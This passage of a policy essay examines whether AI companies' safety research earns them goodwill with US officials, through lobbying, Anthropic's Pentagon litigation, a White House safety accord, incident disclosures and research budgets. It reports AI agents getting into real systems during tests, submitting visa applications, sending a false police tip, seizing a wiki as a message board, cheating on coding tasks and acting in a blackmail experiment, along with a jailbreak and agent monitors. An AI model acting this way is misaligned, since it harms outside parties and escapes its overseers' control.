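Anthropic's lobbying spending had more than doubled in a year to $1.97 million, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia and almost as much as Oracle. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and they reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. The filings don't divide the money among subjects, so they don't show how much Anthropic spent on safety rules. Some of the money may have gone towards winning contracts or defending the use of copyrighted books.

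Campaign funding was much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave in a personal capacity. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds.

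In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is more than five times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Amodei describes such funding as a way to counter Leading the Future. By late September, AI companies and their executives had spent at least $55.7 million on the midterm elections, according to a New York Times count cited in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026).

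A company might sensibly fund both alignment research and political campaigns. Even if research wins officials' trust, that trust helps only with those who are already in office and willing to listen. An alignment paper can do little for a candidate whose opponent has a few million dollars of outside help. Campaign money affects who gets elected, and it can make a legislator nervous about supporting a bill.

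Money could also replace research, as the cheap safety report did in the earlier invented example. If a $20 million donation brought the same access as $60 million of research, even the careful company would have no political reason to do the research. Meta's example suggests that this worry is more than theoretical, and that a company can keep its influence in Washington without much goodwill. Meta refused to sign the EU code and has a weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic, yet it spent three times as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

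OpenAI had done years of alignment research when its president helped fund a campaign against the kind of state laws that many alignment researchers support. The research gave the company credibility but did not determine how people at the company spent their money.

### Entrenchment or support for stricter rules?

Someone who suspects entrenchment would say that Anthropic spends money on elections to gain friends in Congress, then gives them a bill that would protect it from being shut down. Its reputation makes this easier, because a legislator who accepts the company's text can claim to be tough on AI. Preemption would then prevent the states from passing better laws. On this reading, a few large developers deciding how the government may supervise them is a greater danger than start-ups being forced out of the market.

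The alternative explanation is that Anthropic spends money on politics because its rivals do, and because they oppose rules it wants. Its gift went to a group that backs AI safeguards, and it supported SB 53 and the Massachusetts bill when OpenAI did not. If Anthropic had stayed out of elections, Leading the Future would have had fewer well-funded opponents. Amodei says he looked into the economics of regulatory capture during the fight over SB 1047 and concluded that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation made essentially no sense.

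He is mostly right to reject the claim that safety rules are a plot against small competitors, since the laws Anthropic supported largely exempt them. He is less convincing when he rejects the claim that the industry is designing its own supervision. The leaked draft is a fairly good example of that, even if Anthropic wrote it carelessly and with honest intentions. Overall, the state bills suggest that Anthropic was sincere, and the federal draft is the best evidence that it wasn't.

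Amodei has now promised to support measures that would be harder on Anthropic than any of these bills. He listed internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, safety-based limits on the pace of development, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Waiting periods would be a real sacrifice for a company near the front of the race. As of early December these were still promises, and 凤凰网科技 reported that Amodei expected the hard legislative work to come over the next few months.

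## How officials treated safety-minded companies in disputes and after incidents

The Pentagon told a court that it could not trust Anthropic in the same year that congressional offices asked the company to turn its ideas into a bill. Cooperation is a weak test of goodwill, because officials may welcome a safety-minded company simply for offering something they want. A dispute or an embarrassing accident is a better test, because officials then have to decide how much weight to give the company's safety work.

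### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the company's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had not regarded these limits as a security risk. They had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

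In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei defended them partly on technical grounds. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Safety research produces this kind of knowledge about what a model isn't ready to do. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its values, so better test results might not have ended the disagreement.

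Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

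Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

In signalling theory, this refusal was a very convincing signal, because a company that cared little about how people used its models would probably have signed. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But while employers in Spence's theory want the productive workers that signals help them find, the Pentagon wanted a supplier that set no conditions, so officials could believe Anthropic's signal and still dislike what they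 learned from it.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It had also done alignment research for years, so that research doesn't explain why one company got a deal and the other was blacklisted. The more obvious difference is that OpenAI reached terms the Pentagon would accept. How much protection those terms offered is disputed. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

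The break with Anthropic was never complete, because agencies wanted Mythos. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Around then, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Relations worsened again in June. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that Anthropic shut down access to the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the administration put export controls on them. A jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it.

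### When training a model counts as a security risk

Michael set out the official case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic had three ways to influence how people used its commercial models, but two of them hardly worked on military systems:

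- The usage policy was only a contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.
- Monitoring software in the government version gave prompts a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.
- Training, including Anthropic's alignment techniques, did shape the model's behaviour.

Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The company could only train the next version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before anyone used it. The argument that Anthropic might tamper with Claude therefore depended on the company's control over training.

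On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that officials had illegally punished the company for speaking out. By then the government had retreated from the idea of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's dealings with the press and criticism of the Pentagon. Lin found it hard to reconcile officials' stated fears with Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

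The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second, broader law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that exclusion, and on 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. The table compares the two rulings, and its information on the second comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
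|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law that followed a 2010 debate about foreign suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | Officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
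| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote off switch didn't help Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each of them in training.

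That conclusion is awkward for alignment research, because much of the field aims to give developers reliable control over how their models behave, and the majority treated this control as a risk. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google, since every developer shapes its models in training. Anthropic stood out because it had said openly what it would not allow. A developer that trained its models the same way but kept quiet about its limits would have given the Pentagon less to object to.

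The government's position has some merit. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to alter or withhold critical technology can create an operational risk without meaning any harm. A military that plans around a tool needs to know it will work. But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, and a weaker reason to label the old supplier a threat to national security.

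At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges had raised a different concern. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Alignment and interpretability research could make models more predictable, but a supplier that does this research also gains more control over the product. A military customer might therefore value the research but prefer that someone else do it.

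Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that officials disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The judges did not divide neatly by party. Henderson was a Republican appointee, as were both judges in the majority, whom Trump appointed. President Biden appointed Lin, whose court was applying a different law.

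Judge Lin thought officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals majority thought they had responded to the company's refusal to sign. Neither court found that officials had punished it for its research. On either account, years of safety work gave the company little protection after it refused the Pentagon.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.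 Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

### The White House accord

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Amodei went to lunch at the White House. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement there on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

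The accord has four voluntary steps. Companies would set up robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the internal and external auditors' reports. They also agreed to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

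Trump called the accord "morally binding". News accounts of its text mention no penalty for breaking it, and Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already following some of its terms or had promised to. Trump also spoke of a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members.

As written, the accord has more to do with alignment than the June executive order, which concerned hacking ability. Auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is close to the definition of alignment. A company would need alignment research, either its own or the auditor's, for a proper assessment. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord doesn't assign any official to check the findings.

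By the same day, Senate talks on a bill to block unsafe models had stalled, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the accord. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming AI safety failures. This closely matches Yew and Judge's argument that voluntary safety work helps companies put off binding rules, except that, according to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law.

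Companies with much less safety research than Anthropic were included too. xAI had published little alignment work, Meta had refused to sign the EU code, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Huang and Musk sat on either side of Trump at lunch, and afterwards Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward to speak to reporters. Political donations may also have won favour. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with the president. But all six companies were probably too important to leave out, whatever their leaders had given or published.

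Amodei's presence is further evidence that a company can have access without goodwill. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Anthropic's reputation may have helped the White House more than it helped Anthropic that day, because a pledge of self-policing looks more credible when the signatories include the industry's best-known source of warnings about AI.

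Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced innovation with regulation. But it offered none of the things that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said were needed to reduce the danger: strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

### The October disclosures

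Anthropic had been publishing accounts of its models' failures since the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said that on 30 July it had reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured outside testing environment had given them internet access.

In late September Anthropic discovered more incidents, some of which involved government systems. A State Department official said a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a killing from an Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that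 the company notified the State Department on Thursday 8 October and published its own report late the next day.

The timing angered officials because Amodei had met Trump on 29 September and signed a pledge to prevent this sort of behaviour, without mentioning the incidents. "They were hiding the ball," one official said, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews, and that it was working with the government on a process for reporting incidents. Others in the industry complained that the existing process was unclear.

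These accounts are compatible. The public doesn't know how much Anthropic had established by the day of the lunch. If it made the discovery in the last week of September, it took between one and two weeks to tell officials. That would meet California's deadline for reporting safety incidents but miss New York's by a wide margin. An early warning with few details would have had little downside for Anthropic and would have made the accusation of concealment much harder to sustain. But a company that reports before it has checked its records may give officials a wrong account and lose their trust.

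Publishing on Friday evenings didn't help the companies with regulators. Curi wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both did this habitually, and that regulators wondered whether they were trying to limit bad news before going public or were just inexperienced in Washington.

The government had only just organised itself to receive such reports when it complained. On 4 October, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force whose members include the vice-president, the defence secretary and Sacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

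On 9 October the task force said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm and introduce safeguards against a repeat. It also expected Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the people affected. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, but *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

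The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", so alignment problems were now on the federal agenda, mostly because models had misbehaved in public. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

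Michael, the official who had called Anthropic hostile, got the job of building the incident-reporting system through which the company will report its models' failures. Anthropic could reasonably worry about how officials will use what it tells them. But openness would be less of a disadvantage if the reporting duty really bound every developer. Anthropic's disclosure probably did more to bring about federal incident reporting than any of its policy papers, but it also lost the company some officials' trust.

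Officials complained about Anthropic's delay and about what its models had done, not about its decision to investigate them. From the company's side, those complaints are hard to separate from punishment for investigating, so an executive might decide to fund less of the research that uncovers such failures, or to keep the results vague.

A company that stays silent about what its AI agents did also risks being exposed by others. In early September, days after an outside report described the case, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If officials treat companies that report late the same as companies exposed by others, a company that has not yet reported an incident has little reason to do so.

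### Impatience with warnings of catastrophe

Some of the irritation in Washington was about what AI executives said rather than how their models behaved. Curi reported on 24 October that lawmakers and staff in both parties wished AI founders would stop talking about digital sentience and global catastrophe and just build their products safely. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Another Republican senator, John Curtis, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public.

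Democrats had different objections. Representative Ro Khanna criticised executives such as Sam Altman for suggesting that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, and said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political spending. Neither asked for fewer warnings, so the evidence that both parties wanted executives to keep quiet comes mostly from unnamed sources.

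Anthropic's blackmail experiment was meant partly to make an impression on policymakers, and by late 2026 many people in Washington had heard similar findings. Some asked for rules, and others blamed the companies for frightening voters. This mixed response is still a problem for the idea that alarming results earn a hearing. Anthropic made things worse by circulating a draft bill that seemed to contradict its public positions, which gave sceptics reason to doubt its motives as well as its tone.

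Much also depended on who was in office. The Biden administration had welcomed joint safety research with Anthropic, but Basu (2026) writes in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump had "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks". The same work could therefore earn a company goodwill under one president and make it a target under the next. Alignment research often takes years, so a company that funds it for political reasons can't know which officials will be in office when it is finished. Judging by Murphy and Khanna, Democrats might not be much friendlier if they return to power.

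Pleasing the US government can also annoy politicians in other countries. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testing institute, Liam Byrne, a British MP, said that Britain could not lead on AI security if the institute couldn't test the most advanced models before release.

Nearly all of these events involve Anthropic, which makes them hard to generalise from. In the same period, the company refused a Pentagon contract term, criticised the administration and supported regulation. Amodei told staff that its failure to support Trump had counted against it too. A quieter company with the same research might have kept more goodwill. OpenAI is the closest comparison, since it made a deal with the Pentagon and its president donated generously to Trump's side. But its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and by late October the FTC was developing an investigation of both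 companies.

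## Budgets, staffing and research choices: does access pay for alignment research?

Policy access pays for alignment research only if managers fund more of it because of how officials treat the company. Good evidence would be budgets that rose when a strict law was pending and fell after it failed, internal documents that justified a project by its effect on regulators, or a statement to investors that safety research held off regulation. AI companies publish little about their research budgets, and no such internal document seems to have become public. The closest evidence is an Anthropic researcher's statement that the blackmail experiment was meant for policymakers, but he was explaining one experiment, not how the company sets its budget.

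### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it had to describe the risks to its business. These risks fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Where these pages discuss the politics of safety, they mostly describe possible harm to the company. Anthropic warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

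Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic wrote that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and that it might face stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors". If so, research that uncovers a company's own failures harms the company more once officials are watching. This is the opposite of what the four-link chain predicts, but it fits the angry reaction in Washington to Anthropic's October disclosures.

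Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings are unlikely to explain how research wins goodwill in government. But a company that relied on its research for goodwill might have warned that it would lose that goodwill if the research faltered. None of the passages that Nolan and Lansing quote includes such a warning. Anthropic also told investors that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors, and it had no plans to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Taken at face value, this means Anthropic does its safety work despite the politics.

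Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the filing and was playing down its willingness to give up a lot for safety. Its legal structure gives it some freedom to make such sacrifices. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders' company also holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Investors who thought alignment research was a waste of money couldn't easily stop it, so Anthropic might fund the research even if it earned nothing from customers or officials.

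Anthropic also gave investors a commercial reason to care about alignment. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A company that uses agents this heavily in its own research needs them to be reliable even without government oversight.

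### One week of computing power

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. As Anthropic pointed out, safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the figure doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. A team of 50 people studying a small model could cost a lot in salaries but add very little to that percentage.

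Figures from a single week also can't show whether politics affects the budget. Testing that would require figures from before and after an event such as the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March or the federal reporting directive in October. The same figures from a company the event didn't affect would help even more. If safety's share rose at Anthropic and stayed flat elsewhere, politics would be a plausible cause, though accidents at Anthropic could have the same effect.

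Better data may follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company published the figures partly to give governments a better view of its work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, argues that rivals who publish nothing may now seem to have something to hide. But Anthropic acknowledged that comparisons between companies would need a common method and outside verification. Until then, a rival could report a higher share of safety work just by counting more of its work as safety.

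### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known promise about an alignment budget. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on this problem over those four years.

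OpenAI's 20% promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of what the company had in mid-2023. If a company with 100,000 chips sets aside 20,000 for alignment and owns a million chips three years later, the same 20,000 are 2% of the total. The wording also left it unclear whether the team would get the full 20% every year or have to spread it over four years. The 20% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of one week's research computing.

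OpenAI announced the team seven weeks after Sam Altman testified before the Senate and about two weeks before the White House published the companies' voluntary commitments. That timing would fit a political motive, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI approved the 20% to please officials. Sutskever and Leike had their own reasons to want the work done, and ChatGPT's success had made the problem seem more urgent.

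Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

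Leike joined Anthropic that month to lead similar work, and John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment research, followed him in August. By closing the team, OpenAI ended a particular commitment and lost some of its leading researchers, but it kept publishing alignment research. In 2025, for example, its researchers used one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks.

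OpenAI lost some goodwill in Congress. In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman asking about safety, including whether the company would honour the 20% pledge. Altman answered publicly on 1 August that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". That could include content filters and security work, which the original pledge did not cover. In the same post he said OpenAI was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model.

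The testing agreement followed at the end of August, a little over three months after OpenAI dissolved its main long-term alignment team. The government had wanted access to the maker of ChatGPT, and the team's dissolution evidently didn't change that.

This is one of the few cases where alignment work and access moved in different directions, so it is stronger evidence than another example of a company that has both. But it is a single case, the institute may have been negotiating before the team closed, and officials may have known little about how OpenAI divided its chips. The senators' letter also shows that a precise promise can later embarrass a company. Altman's answer suggests that a company can deal with the embarrassment at little expense by widening the promise and offering access to a model. This exchange resembles the hypothetical case in which officials accept a $10 million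 report in place of expensive research.

### Results that officials can use

Part of the reason may be that officials can't do much with long-term alignment research. If a test shows that a model can break into a type of network, an agency can warn the network's owners or ask the developer to delay the release. A biological-weapons test can lead just as directly to a safeguard. American testing concentrates on these dangers, and officials can compare the results with what they already know about hackers and weapons.

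The Superalignment team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), studies how people will supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, a question that is harder to turn into policy. Such systems didn't exist yet, so the researchers used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model that was about as capable as GPT-2 and made many mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the smaller model. With an improved training method, it performed almost as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, though still worse than GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

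That is encouraging if a person supervising a superhuman system is in a similar position to the small model. But the two situations differ in important ways, since a superhuman system might make different errors or learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. An official could learn from the paper that a research direction looked promising, but not whether a model was safe to release. They would probably also need an alignment researcher's help to judge the work.

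A company that wanted access cheaply might therefore prefer testing models for hacking and weapons capabilities, or vivid demonstrations like the blackmail experiment, over research on training methods. If companies are responding to this incentive, policy access may be changing the mix of safety research without increasing alignment spending, and could even reduce it. Nobody has published budgets detailed enough to check this.

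### The change in Anthropic's interpretability work

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved very hard to reach. The team was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic was already building monitors on them. Lindsey cautioned that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against a misbehaving model.

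The reasons Lindsey gave for this choice were about which methods worked and how soon they would help. Anthropic also has an obvious use for better monitors on its own agents. The choice would also fit a response to officials, because a monitor that describes in plain words what a model is doing is much easier to show a regulator than a theory of neural networks, and the federal task force had commissioned its study of model control only weeks earlier. But without an internal document that mentions regulators, there is no good reason to attribute the choice to them.

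The change suggests that long-term research can lose out even at a company strongly committed to safety. People who think AI will become dangerous within two years should welcome the move, since a complete theory that took ten years would come too late, but those who expect more time might worry that no company will now pay for the harder problem. If officials wanted the slower work to continue, they would probably have to fund it themselves, because being consulted more often gives companies no particular reason to choose it.

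### How much safety would the market buy?

Customers also pay for safety, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* offers a way to work out how much. In its model, the provider and the competing firms that build products on its system, such as travel agencies with chatbots, act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its system.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the system.
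3. Each firm adds safety training of its own.
4. The firms compete for consumers.

The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the basic version, the provider isn't liable for accidents and its reputation doesn't suffer, so it invests in safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer system. But because the provider bargains with the firms over that fee, it gets only part of what its investment saves them, and may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

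Some invented numbers make this clearer. There are eight firms, and each wants 10 units of safety training suited to its business. A unit costs $1 million, whoever buys it. The provider's training benefits all eight firms but suits each of them less well, so a total of *n* units from the provider is worth only √*n* units to each firm. The system starts with one unit already built in. The provider therefore spends *n* − 1 million dollars, and its training saves the firms 8√*n* million. If bargaining gives the provider half of that saving, its gain in millions is:

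4√*n* − (*n* − 1)

This is largest when *n* is 4. The industry as a whole keeps the full saving, so its gain is 8√*n* − (*n* − 1), which is largest when *n* is 16.

| | Provider chooses for itself | Cheapest for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's spending | $3 million | $15 million |
| Units each firm gets from the provider | 2 | 4 |
| Each firm's own spending | $8 million | $6 million |
| Total spending | $67 million | $63 million |

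Every product ends up with 10 units of safety in both columns. The provider's low spending makes that safety $4 million more expensive, because eight firms have to duplicate work that the provider could have done once. In other cases only the provider does safety training, and its low spending can leave the products less safe. The paper also finds that competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, since each wants an advantage over the others.

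Penalties and subsidies affect different companies. In the example, higher fines for accidents would make each firm aim for more than 10 units, but the provider would still spend $3 million, because its training would save the firms no more than before. A subsidy covering half the provider's costs would lead it to choose 16 units, at a public cost of $7.5 million. The firms would then spend less, and the products would be no safer. A law that required 16 units would have the same effect without public money but would cut the provider's gain from $5 million to $1 million. A much stricter law could drive the provider out of the market.

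The paper leaves out policy access, but access could work like a subsidy. The provider in the example loses $4 million by raising its spending to the level that is best for the industry, so it would do this voluntarily if access were worth more than that to it. Officials would have to check what the provider had spent and deny it access if it had spent less. They have seldom done anything like this, as CAISI's agreement with xAI showed.

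The model is a poor guide to the most ambitious alignment research because it leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers ordinary failures that more training data can reduce, such as toxic answers. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give bad advice, but they have much less reason to pay for research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. Political rewards could make the most difference to this long-term research, but officials also find it the hardest to judge.

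Companies may also underfund alignment research because, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, safety research has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to other companies. (Trout works for a company that insures AI and thinks insurers could help correct this.) A rival can use a published alignment method for free. Goodwill might make up for some of that loss, since the rival can't copy the discoverer's reputation as easily. But when officials treat the whole industry alike, the rival gets the same access without paying for the research.

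### Do written commitments match practice?

Officials who can't judge research or see budgets can at least read a company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

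Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is compared with others that have managed serious risks for decades. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised a good deal more without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions about risk and who audits them, and which a company can arrange without any scientific breakthrough.

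Alignment was one of the frameworks' weak areas. Plans for reducing the risk of losing control of a model were badly underdeveloped, and companies usually described open research questions instead of the specific measures the criteria called for. The frameworks covered hacking and weapons better. That emphasis matches what American officials ask about, but it also reflects how little anyone knew about preventing loss of control, so the documents don't show whether officials' interests shaped it.

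The scores rate companies' written commitments, and a company can do much more or much less than it promises. If the reports about its computing power are right, Superalignment is a clear case of a company doing less. Promises can also change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* reports a similar change at Anthropic, the company with the highest score. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, described the original pledge as a promise to stop building models if their abilities exceeded Anthropic's capacity to control them.

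Regulation may encourage vague promises. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "may consider" instead of "will" makes fewer commitments it could break, and Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks used such language for important decisions like pausing development. If officials mainly check that a framework exists and that the company follows it, a cautious lawyer will advise promising less. Published scores encourage firmer promises. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, so it would be worth scoring the same companies again now that more laws refer to their frameworks.

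### The model OpenAI shelved

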